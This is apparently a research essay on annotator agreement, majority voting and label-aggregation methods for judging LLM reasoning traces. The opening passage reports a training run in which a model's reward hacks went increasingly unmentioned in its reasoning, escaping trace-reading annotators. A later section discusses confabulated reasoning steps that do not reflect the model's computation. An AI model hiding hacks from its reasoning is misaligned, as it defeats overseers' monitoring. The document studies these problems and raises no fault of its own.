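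Careful annotators who could recognise a hack only when the model wrote about it would have missed about one in nine hacks at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. They could have agreed perfectly, and might well have reported that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to released systems. But the problem for annotators is general, and an obvious remedy is to show them the model's solution as well as its trace.

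### Agreement within and between panels

Annotators may agree only because they share a background, and Wong and colleagues mention graduate students who share an office. To find out how far agreement extends beyond one group, they had panels in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest label the same videos. They call the agreement between people from different panels cross-replication reliability. The last column below gives the similarity between the panels, calculated from the three kappas as described earlier.

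| Emotion | Panels | Kappa within each | Kappa between them | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On contentment, the Kuala Lumpur panel had the highest internal agreement of the three but no detectable agreement with either of the others. Anyone who saw only the internal figures would probably have picked its labels as the best. They may still be the best, because there is no reference label for contentment and the word may mean different things to people in different places. For awe, by contrast, individuals rarely agreed, even within a city, but the two panels' labels were fairly similar overall.

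A project labelling traces could do the same on a small scale by giving its codebook and a sample of traces to a second team that has never worked with the first. Unofficial Google Data Science treats agreement between the teams as a measure of validity if the second team are experts. That seems reasonable for finding errors in a proof but is less convincing for judging causal influence, where expertise in mathematics may not help.

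### Agreement and correctness, question by question

Even within one project, the questions annotators agree on most are not always the ones they answer most accurately. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* by Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), a team of students read 200 papers that used machine learning and answered up to 15 questions about how each paper's training data had been labelled. At least four students read each paper. They then discussed their disagreements, and the team leader had the final say. Like reasoning traces, research papers are long texts in which a reader can easily overlook something.

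| Question | Papers on which all agreed | First answers that matched the final label | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper present a new classifier? | 66.0% | 84.8% | 0.67 |
| Did people label the training data? | 46.5% | 77.3% | 0.52 |
| How many people did the labelling? | 50.5% | 69.3% | 0.28 |
| Does the paper report agreement between them? | 55.5% | 85.8% | 0.12 |

The students agreed unanimously more often on the number of labellers than on whether people had labelled the training data, yet their first answers about the number were less often correct (69.3% against 77.3%). Across all the questions in the published table, though, those with more unanimous agreement generally had more correct answers (a correlation of about 0.81). Alpha was a much worse guide to correctness, with a correlation of about −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few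 questions. Geiger and colleagues advise against relying on alpha for their data because the answers to many questions were highly skewed.

The correlation of 0.81 is partly a result of how "correct" is defined here, as matching the label the team settled on. If every student made the same mistake and nobody noticed it later, their answer would count as both unanimous and correct.

Most disagreements arose because some students found information that others missed. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that information nobody found was probably not in the paper. That inference is sound if people miss things independently. If each of four readers has a 30% chance of overlooking a sentence, all four will overlook it less than 1% of the time. But if they all skim the same kind of passage, they may all miss a sentence there every time. Similarly, annotators of a long trace may all miss an error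 in the middle of a routine calculation.

### Three meanings of shared understanding

Researchers have interpreted agreement in quite different ways. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found earlier authors treating it as the accuracy of the labels, as the objectivity of the decisions, or as a sign of how well researchers understand the judgements they ask for. When a team reports that its annotators share an understanding of reasoning traces, it could mean that they:

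- apply the codebook in the same way
- read the text in the same way
- grasp what the model did

High agreement beyond chance is good evidence that annotators apply the codebook in the same way, at least to the traces in the sample. But the agreement may not come from the codebook itself, especially when the annotators also wrote the paper, as Lee and colleagues did. New annotators who have only the written codebook can test this. If they agree with each other much less than the original team did, or agree on different labels, the codebook is incomplete.

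Agreement is weaker evidence that annotators read the text in the same way, because they can choose the same label for different reasons. Two annotators might both mark step 3 of the bakery trace as wrong, one because 9 × 6 is 54 and the other because they think the afternoon bags should not count. Asking them for a correction would separate these readings, since only the first annotator would write "54", but asking where the error is would not. Free-text reasons reveal more than a correction, but somebody then has to judge whether two reasons match, and people can disagree about that too.

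When annotators give a whole trace a single label, comparing where they locate the error is a useful test of whether they read the trace the same way. Two annotators who both reject a trace may have found different errors, or one may have found a real error while the other flagged something that was correct.

Agreement about the text is weak evidence that annotators understand what the model did. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the step that readers agreed on was the influential one only 40% of the time. To test understanding directly, researchers can ask annotators to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, such as whether the model will still answer 38 if someone changes 84 to 90 in step 2 and lets it continue. Researchers should compare the annotators' score with that of someone who always predicts "no change".

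### Judges who agreed with each other but not with the activations

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues compared labels based on reading the trace with labels based on the model's activations to find out when a model settles on its answer. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. At the end of each step, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities for the next word, to estimate how strongly the model favoured the correct answer. They compared this estimate with whether the trace had already stated the answer.

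They sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In "premature convergence", the model settles on the answer at least two steps before stating it. A "confabulated step" is a mismatched step during which the estimated probability of the answer hardly changes, as if the answer were already fixed and the model were just continuing to write. In one case, that probability was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps.

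Three LLM judges each assigned one of the five types to 300 cases. All three chose the same type in 71% of cases, pairs agreed in 77% to 82%, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.78. With pairwise agreement of about 80%, the judges' average accuracy could be at most 90%. But their majority label matched the label from the activations in only 24% of cases. The judges chose premature convergence 82% of the time, whereas confabulated steps made up 58% of the mismatches that the activation-based method detected. Because the judges favoured one label so strongly, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36.

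Comparing the 24% with the 58% does not establish Li and colleagues' interpretation that confabulated steps look like real deliberation to anyone who reads only the text. The main text describes the judges as having only the trace, but according to the appendix they also received summary signals from the activation analysis. The judges also gave each trace one label, while the 58% counts individual steps. A trace in which the model decides early can contain dozens of confabulated steps, so both labels can be right. In a larger set of 12,004 traces, 2,123 showed premature convergence above the team's threshold, and all of these also showed at least one other type.

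It is also unclear what the judges would have scored by chance. If the 300 cases contained equal numbers of the five types, judges who ignored the traces would match 20% of the labels. A score of 24% would then mean that the two sets of labels were almost unrelated, but it would not show which set was wrong.

Agreement between readers, however high, cannot establish whether the model still needed the text it was writing. The activations are the better reference for that one narrow question. In experiments by Li and colleagues, cutting a trace off at a purely confabulated step left the final answer correct more often, by 7.8 percentage points, than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of such steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

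For the five types as a whole, neither the judges' labels nor the estimate is a good reference. The estimate tracks only the correct answer, so it can miss a model's commitment to a wrong one. It can also lag behind the text. In one trace, the model derived that an expression is at least 16 while the estimated probability of the answer was still 0.00. The estimate rose to 1.00 at the next step, when the model stated that the minimum was 16. The 24% therefore does not measure the judges' accuracy. A fairer test would have the judges label single steps, let them choose several types, and score them against the results of cutting the trace.

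Three human annotators also labelled 100 mismatches, and their agreement was 0.71 (AC1). They saw a summary of how the estimate changed over the trace, so their agreement shows that people can apply the five definitions to that summary in roughly the same way. It does not show that they could have recognised the types from the text. The paper does not report how often their labels matched the activations.

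### Random and patterned mistakes

Two sets of labels with the same agreement can have very different effects on a model trained on them. In one set, the annotators might make occasional slips on all kinds of steps, which a model cannot learn much from. In the other, one annotator might approve every unit conversion without checking it, and a model can learn from this that unit conversions are always correct. If the same annotator also labels the test set, the model will score higher for approving incorrect conversions.

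Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data, where they knew every true label. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels and added mistakes to imitate a human annotator. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest, once against the simulated annotator's labels and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of error, with kappas from 0 to 1.

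When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the annotator's. It had learned to ignore the mistakes, even at very low kappas. In this case, low agreement made the network look less accurate than it was, because its correct answers counted as wrong wherever the annotator had made a mistake.

When the simulated annotator instead overused the least common label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower kappas its measured accuracy was too high. If the relationship between the input and the true label was very strong, measured accuracy became misleading below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, accuracy was misleading even at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly tolerate. With a weak one, accuracy could be misleading even above 0.8.

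These thresholds come from an artificial task with one input feature, so they do not transfer to reasoning traces. The difference between random and patterned mistakes still applies, and Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on a single coefficient. For example, they suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. A relationship suggests that the disagreement is not random.

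That test cannot work when annotators choose only between "correct" and "wrong", because every disagreement between two annotators then consists of one "correct" and one "wrong". A simple alternative is to count how often each annotator was the stricter one. If two annotators disagree on 40 steps and the same one chose "wrong" on 36 of them, they are almost certainly applying different standards. Sorting the disputed steps by type, such as arithmetic or unit conversion, may then show where their standards differ.

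None of these checks can find mistakes that both annotators make, because those mistakes never appear among their disagreements. Finding them requires items with reference labels from another source, such as traces with planted errors.

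## What majority voting does to accuracy

If two of three annotators mark a step as wrong, a majority vote makes "wrong" the final label. The main argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that:

- there are two possible answers, and exactly one is right
- every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half
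- the voters' mistakes are independent of each other

Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The number of voters, *n*, should be odd to rule out ties. The chance that exactly *h* of them are right is:

C(*n*, *h*) × *p*ʰ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ

If *n* annotators judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *h* of them are right is C(*n*, *h*) *p*ʰ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ, where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* annotators out of *n*. Adding this up for every *h* above half of *n* gives the chance that the majority is right. For three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, it is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

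| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains where the gain comes from. Two extra voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. Corrections are more common when *p* is above one half. Below one half, the reverse is true, so accuracy in the 40% row falls as voters are added.

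The table averages over all possible vote splits, but a team also knows the split for each vote. A majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵈ). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 voters with 70% accuracy, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. Because only the lead matters, two annotators who agree are as likely to be right as that 8–6 majority, and a 6–5 majority is no more likely to be right than a single annotator. A dataset that records only the winning label omits the lead needed to calculate this probability.

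### Does the question have one right answer?

The theorem applies only if the question has a right answer before anyone votes. *Jury Theorems*, the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the problem with political votes is often that the question is ambiguous, rather than that it has no right answer. The same seems true of traces. The question of whether 9 × 6 is 56 has one right answer, but if a codebook allows two roles for a step, a vote only shows which reading is more common. The question of which step influenced the model has a right answer only once the team has defined influence.

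### Better than chance on which items?

Annotators can judge most items correctly overall and still misjudge most of the items that matter most. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study who saw a full trace accepted 76% of right answers but rejected only about 45% of wrong ones. Suppose 11 such people vote, with the same chances on every problem and independent mistakes. Their majority would accept 97% of right answers and reject 37% of wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from about 60% to about 67%, but the panel would catch fewer wrong answers than one person does.

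Average accuracy can also fall as the panel grows. Suppose annotators have a 90% chance of voting correctly on half of the items, which are easy, and a 40% chance on the other half, where the trace is misleading. A single annotator scores 65%. A panel of three scores 66%, since it gains more on the easy items than it loses on the misleading ones. Larger panels do worse than a panel of three because accuracy on the easy items has little room left to rise, while accuracy on the misleading ones keeps falling. A panel of 11 is right on nearly all of the easy items and about 25% of the misleading ones, which gives 62%. A very large panel would score 50%.

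*Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading items. It requires the chance of a right vote to exceed one half by any given amount on at least as many items as it falls short by that amount. For example, items with a 60% chance must be at least as common as items with a 40% chance. Larger panels are then more accurate, but their accuracy approaches the share of items on which voters beat chance (plus half the share on which they exactly match it). The mixture of 90% and 40% items breaks this condition because it has no 60% items. The condition would hold if 50% of items had a 90% chance of a right vote, 30% had a 60% chance and 20% had a 40% chance. One annotator would then score 71%, a panel of 11 would score 78%, and no panel's expected accuracy would exceed 80%.

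For a project that labels traces, the important quantity is therefore the share of items that most annotators get wrong, which an average accuracy score does not show. A team can estimate this share by having many people label a small set of items that already have reference labels, then checking for each item whether most of them got it wrong.

### Correlated errors

Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share the trace, the codebook and sometimes a set of suggested labels. *Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. Voters may share misleading evidence, a way of thinking or a noisy room.

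A formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into an effective number of votes. If *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors, then:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With five voters and *r* = 0.5, the effective number of votes is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. However many voters the team adds, this number stays below 1 / *r*, which here is 2.

The formula is a useful warning but does not determine how accurate the majority will be. Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right on 84% of items. Now suppose *r* is 0.5 because they all copy the same suggested label on half of the items and judge the others independently. If the suggestions are also right 70% of the time, the majority is right on 77% of items. Alternatively, all five might be right on 54% of the items and each have an independent 35% chance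 of being right on the rest. Individual accuracy and *r* are the same as in the copying example, but the majority is right on only 65% of items, which is worse than one annotator.

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions can still hold when votes are correlated, if the average correlation stays below a limit. According to Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, this limit is lower for larger panels. Kaniovski also shows that the effect of correlation depends on its pattern. In one family of cases, it doesn't change the majority's accuracy. In another, where votes are correlated only in pairs, positive correlation lowers accuracy, and adding voters can reduce it further until the panel reaches a certain size. If each voter is 70% accurate and the correlation is 0.2, his formula for this second case gives a majority accuracy of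 73.4% with three voters and 69.5% with eleven.

The correlation between LLM judges can be much higher than 0.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step first raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

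Kohli stresses that the panel was no better than its best member, who scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Comparing the panel with the best judge is demanding, because a team needs reference labels to find out who that judge is. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so using the panel would still have been better, on average, than picking one judge at random.

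Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. Some of the models' "errors" may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

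Repeated runs of a single model can share errors too. When Dekoninck and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of GPT-5, agreement with the human labels rose only from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the runs had made errors independently, it would have risen to 99%. No judge could be expected to reach 99%, because the human labels also contain mistakes, but such a small gain suggests that GPT-5 mostly repeated its errors from run to run.

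### Voting on the first wrong step

An annotator who looks for the first error in a 20-step trace has 21 options, including "no error", so a panel may have no majority. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, point out that this can happen with as few as three options. Three annotators may each pick a different one, or four may split 2–1–1. The team can then ask the annotators to reconsider, drop the item, choose among their answers at random, or accept the most common answer even without a majority, which is called plurality voting.

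Plurality voting can find the right answer even when each annotator is right less than half the time. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that a large panel will almost certainly find the right option if its members vote independently and each is more likely to choose it than any single wrong option. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of picking the right step and a 10% chance of picking each of six wrong ones. With three annotators, at least two pick the right step 35% of the time, at least two pick the same wrong step 17% of the time, and all three differ 48% of the time. If the team breaks ties at random, accuracy is 47% with three annotators and about 79% with 11.

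This improvement depends on the wrong votes being scattered across different steps. If the right step gets 40% of the votes but the step where the error becomes obvious gets 45%, a large panel will almost always choose the wrong one. Something similar may have limited accuracy in Levy and colleagues' experiment, where the readers' most popular step was right on 40% of the questions. With 80 readers, chance had little influence on which step came first, so more readers would probably not have helped much.

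Plurality voting can also hide an error that most of the panel saw. Suppose two of five annotators approve a trace and the other three object to steps 6, 7 and 9 respectively. "No error" wins with two votes, although three people found fault. The panel can avoid this by voting first on whether there is an error and then, if it finds one, on where it is.

Plurality voting also ignores how close two choices are. If five annotators choose steps 7, 8, 9, 12 and 12, step 12 wins, although the other three chose neighbouring steps earlier in the trace. The median, the middle choice when they are put in order, is step 9. Under Michael Morreau's jury theorem for grades, summarised in *Jury Theorems*, the median converges on the right position as the panel grows if annotators are independent, have the same tendencies, and each have less than a 50% chance of choosing too early and less than a 50% chance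 of choosing too late. Annotators who notice an error only when it causes a contradiction may well choose too late at least half the time. The median is also a poor choice when annotators have found two separate errors, since it may fall on a harmless step between them.

### How voting affects reliability

The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how reliable the average of *k* ratings will be from the reliability *r* of a single one:

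reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is a correlation between ratings rather than between errors. If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, five raters combined have a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that researchers who use combined labels should report the reliability of those labels, not only that of individual raters. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two panels' combined labels. To measure it, they twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 from the single-rating figure, very close to the measured value.

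The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. A team that uses majority votes can recruit a second panel and compare the two panels' results. If it already has many labels per item, it can instead simulate panels by drawing labels at random. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings as well as that of the majority votes, because it shows how well the labelling process works.

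A panel can become very reliable without becoming accurate, because voting removes only the mistakes that vary from person to person. On the misleading items, each annotator has a 40% chance of being right, so two annotators would agree on 52% of them. Two panels of 101 would each choose the wrong label about 98% of the time, so they would agree on about 96% of the items, and the second panel would appear to confirm the first panel's mistakes.

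### Labelling nine test sets again

Voting does not guarantee reliability either. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated a project by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, who had used an algorithm to find likely labelling errors in well-known test sets. For each one, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had judged whether the original label was right, and the label stood if at least three confirmed it. Wong and colleagues collected five new votes per item and compared the new majority with the earlier one.

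The table shows Krippendorff's alpha. The last column comes from a pilot in which two new panels of more qualified workers labelled a sample of about 100 items from each set.

| Test set | Individual workers, original project | Majority labels, original against new | Majority labels, more qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (text) | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Amazon (text) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
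| IMDB (text) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| QuickDraw (images) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| MNIST (images) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet (images) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Wong and colleagues describe the majority labels for the three text sets as having zero reliability, because the coefficients were not significantly above zero. That may be slightly too strong, since the Amazon and IMDB sets each have at least 1,000 items and a simple test on the published figures suggests that their reliability is a little above zero. But a coefficient of 0.07 is useless in practice. Raw agreement between the two majorities was 59% to 76% on these sets, which would have made the labels look much more reliable.

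Voting improved reliability on most of the image sets, but on ImageNet the majority labels were less reliable than individual workers had been in the original project. The new ImageNet workers agreed with each other much less than the original ones (0.22 against 0.47), so the team had evidently not reproduced the original conditions exactly. The team lacked the example images that the original workers had seen, and the pool of workers may have changed.

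These results are for items chosen for their difficulty, so they don't describe the test sets as a whole. Trace projects sometimes select items similarly. Pham and colleagues, for example, took their test traces from cases where LLM judges disagreed. A vote of five may not settle the label for such items.

Better-qualified workers gave more reliable majority labels on all nine sets, although the gain on ImageNet was tiny. Part of the improvement may come from the study's design, because the pilot compared two panels from the same pool, whereas the main study compared new workers with workers from the original project. The large gain on Amazon reviews, from 0.07 to 0.64, is still a good reason to improve the annotators before adding more. The study did not measure either panel's accuracy.

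### When more votes help

Extra votes help most when annotators are usually right and their mistakes are careless slips. For example, they help in finding rare errors. In the earlier case, where 4% of steps are wrong and annotators judge both correct and wrong steps with 96% accuracy, only half the steps that one annotator labels "wrong" are actually wrong. If annotators' mistakes are independent, this share rises to 90% with a majority of three and almost 99% with a majority of five. It also depends on the margin. A 2–1 vote for "wrong" is right half the time, the same as a single label, while a unanimous vote of three is right 99.8% of the time.

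According to Wong and colleagues, early studies of online workers, including two from 2008 by Rion Snow's team and Victor Sheng's team, found that a few non-experts together could roughly match an expert. Wong and Paritosh add that in Snow's study, average ratings correlated more strongly with expert judgements than individual ratings did. Snow's team studied language tasks, and the result may carry over to simple checks such as the multiplication in the bakery trace. It is less likely to hold for a research-level proof, where non-experts may all lack the same knowledge.

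The number of votes to collect per trace also depends on what the labels are for. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, a model learned to ignore random mistakes in its training labels, so a team collecting training data may do better to label more traces once than fewer traces several times. Repeated votes are more useful for a test set, where even random mistakes distort a model's score.

Majority voting works poorly for errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, warn that it can eliminate right answers that only a few people gave. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error and never raises a false alarm. A majority of three will report the error only 22% of the time, less often than one annotator working alone, but at least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time. The experts whom Kamoi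 and colleagues tested were close to this pattern. They missed some errors but were nearly always right when they reported one. With annotators like these, a team would do better to check every reported error than to take a majority vote.

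## Weighting votes by reliability, confidence or prediction

Suppose one annotator is right about 90% of steps, two others are right about 60%, and all three make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 32.4% of steps, the best annotator and only one of the others are right on 43.2%, and only the two weaker annotators are right on 3.6%. A majority vote is therefore right on about 79% of steps, compared with 90% for the best annotator alone.

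### Weights from known accuracy

An annotator with accuracy *p* says "correct" with probability *p* if the step is correct and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. A "correct" label therefore multiplies the odds that the step is correct by *p* / (1 − *p*), and a "wrong" label divides them by the same number. If mistakes are independent, the factors from different annotators multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote should have the weight:

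*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The team adds the weights of the "correct" votes, subtracts those of the "wrong" votes, and adds the prior log-odds that the step is correct. An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is wrong more than half the time has a negative weight.

In a panel of three, an annotator who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 2.20, and two who are 60% accurate get 0.41 each. The two weaker annotators' weights add up to 0.81, so the best annotator always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time. If the two were each more than 75% accurate, they would rightly outvote the best annotator whenever they agreed with each other. If they were each 80% accurate, a simple majority vote would be the best rule and would be right 93% of the time.

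Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no rule does better than the weighted vote if the voters' accuracies are known, their mistakes are independent and no label is favoured in advance. They simulated four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on 10,000 two-option questions. The plain vote was right on 85.1% of the questions, the best voter on 90.3% and the weighted vote on 91.4%.

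For *K* possible labels, the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)). With eight step roles, two annotators who are each 60% accurate and choose the same role have a combined weight of 4.70, more than the 4.14 of one who is 90% accurate. The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the seven wrong roles.

A single accuracy figure works poorly for rare errors. Suppose an expert objects to 80% of wrong steps and 1% of correct ones. An objection from this expert multiplies the odds that a step is wrong by 80, while a verdict of "correct" divides them by only about five. If 4% of steps are wrong, a step the expert objects to has a 77% chance of being wrong. A team therefore needs separate rates for misses and false alarms.

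### Estimating error rates from the votes

Teams seldom know these rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing any true answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records, but the method suits any set of labels. It treats the true label of each item as hidden and gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person uses each label for each true label. The estimation goes back and forth between the two:

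1. Take the majority label of each item as a provisional truth.
2. Count how often each annotator departs from it, and in which direction.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the chance of each label for every item.
4. Return to step 2, using the chances as fractional counts, and continue until the numbers settle.

In the invented example below, Ana, Ben and Cora have labelled 20 steps. Each row is a pattern of votes.

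| Number of steps | Ana | Ben | Cora | Majority | Chance of "wrong" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | 2% |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | 10% |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | 10% |
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | 64% |
| 1 | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | 36% |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | 90% |
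| 3 | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | 90% |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 98% |

The majority calls 12 steps correct and 8 wrong. Ana said "wrong" on 1 of the 12 and on 7 of the 8. Ben said "correct" on 9 of the 12 but also on 3 of the 8, and so did Cora. For the step that only Ana marked as wrong, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- if the step is correct: 12/20 × 1/12 × 9/12 × 9/12 = 0.028
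- if the step is wrong: 8/20 × 7/8 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 0.049

The chance that the step is wrong is 0.049 / (0.028 + 0.049), or 64%, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two. In the second round, Ben's and Cora's estimated hit rates for wrong steps fall from 63% to 54%, and the chance that the step is wrong rises to 76%.

Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, a university lecture, compares the Dawid–Skene method with majority voting on 80 simulated items. One annotator is an expert, one is decent, one overuses a label and one guesses. The majority was right on 71.2% of the items and Dawid–Skene on 78.8%, a difference of six items. However, the lecture also reports that the items on which the two methods differed split eight to four in favour of Dawid–Skene, which would imply a difference of only four. When the guesser became 70% accurate, the gain shrank to about one percentage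 point.

The method needs many votes. With eight roles, each annotator's confusion matrix has 56 separate rates, many of them for roles that seldom occur. Two annotators are too few even with two labels, because their votes give three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each person and the share of steps that are correct. Three annotators give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. *MR-ALIGN*, with its two PhD students, could not have used the method without outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two LLM classifiers, but used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

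The votes also fit equally well if "correct" and "wrong" are swapped throughout and every annotator's error rates are adjusted to match. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees more with the majority vote. The method's answer can differ from the majority's on single items, but it relies on majorities being right overall.

### Difficult steps and careless annotators

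Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added difficulty in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, which introduced a model called GLAD. It gives each annotator one ability, α, and each item one value for how easy it is, β:

chance of a right label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability (α) of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. The log-odds weight of a vote in this model is α × β, so the lower β of a harder step reduces the weight of every vote on it by the same factor. With two labels and even starting odds, difficulty therefore cannot change which label wins for given abilities. It does lower the model's confidence in that label, and it affects the ability estimates, because a mistake on a hard step lowers an annotator's estimated ability only slightly.

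GLAD has two drawbacks for traces. As *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out, GLAD does not let accuracy depend on the true label, so it cannot describe an annotator who reliably approves correct steps but overlooks wrong ones. It also assumes that an annotator with positive ability is right more than half the time on every item, however hard, so it cannot represent a misleading step that most competent annotators get wrong. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that this minimum remains one half even when there are many labels and a guess would be right much less often.

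MACE (Hovy and colleagues, 2013) is designed for panels with careless members. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists it among models for detecting spammers and adversaries. MACE assumes that an annotator either knows the label and gives it, or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit. It estimates how often each annotator ignores the item and which labels they then favour. With eight roles, this takes 8 numbers per annotator instead of the 56 in a full confusion matrix. MACE can expose someone who clicks "correct" to finish early, but like Gwet's AC1, it does not account for annotators who examine a step and confidently make the same mistake.

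### When annotators share a mistake

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora each judge the same 100 steps. Twenty of the steps are wrong, and ten of those are unit conversions. Ana checks every step and is always right. Ben and Cora approve every unit conversion without checking it, but judge all the other steps correctly. Ana's true accuracy is therefore 100%, while Ben and Cora are each 90% accurate.

The majority label is "correct" for the ten bad conversions, so Ana appears to have raised ten false alarms. Dawid and Skene's method then estimates that Ben and Cora are perfect and Ana is 90% accurate, when in fact Ana is perfect and the other two are 90% accurate. More rounds do not correct these estimates, because they fit the votes perfectly. If Ben and Cora overlooked half of the wrong steps independently, one would sometimes object when the other did not. They never disagree, and under the model's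 assumption of independence this can only count as evidence of skill.

LLM judges share many mistakes, so they are a good test of the problem. The table shows accuracy in three sets of experiments. The weights in the fourth column are calculated from the votes alone, on the assumption that judges make mistakes independently. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that also estimates which judges tend to vote together.

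| Source | Task | Plain vote | Weights assuming independence | Model of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence relations (MNLI) | 72.0% | 70.7% | – |
| Kohli | Sentence relations (SNLI) | 77.7% | 77.6% | – |
| Kohli | Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | – |
| Kohli | Comparing two answers | 92.7% | 92.7% | – |
| Ai and colleagues | Comparing two answers | 72.2% | 73.7% | – |
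| Ai and colleagues | Multiple-choice exams | 89.3% | 90.4% | – |
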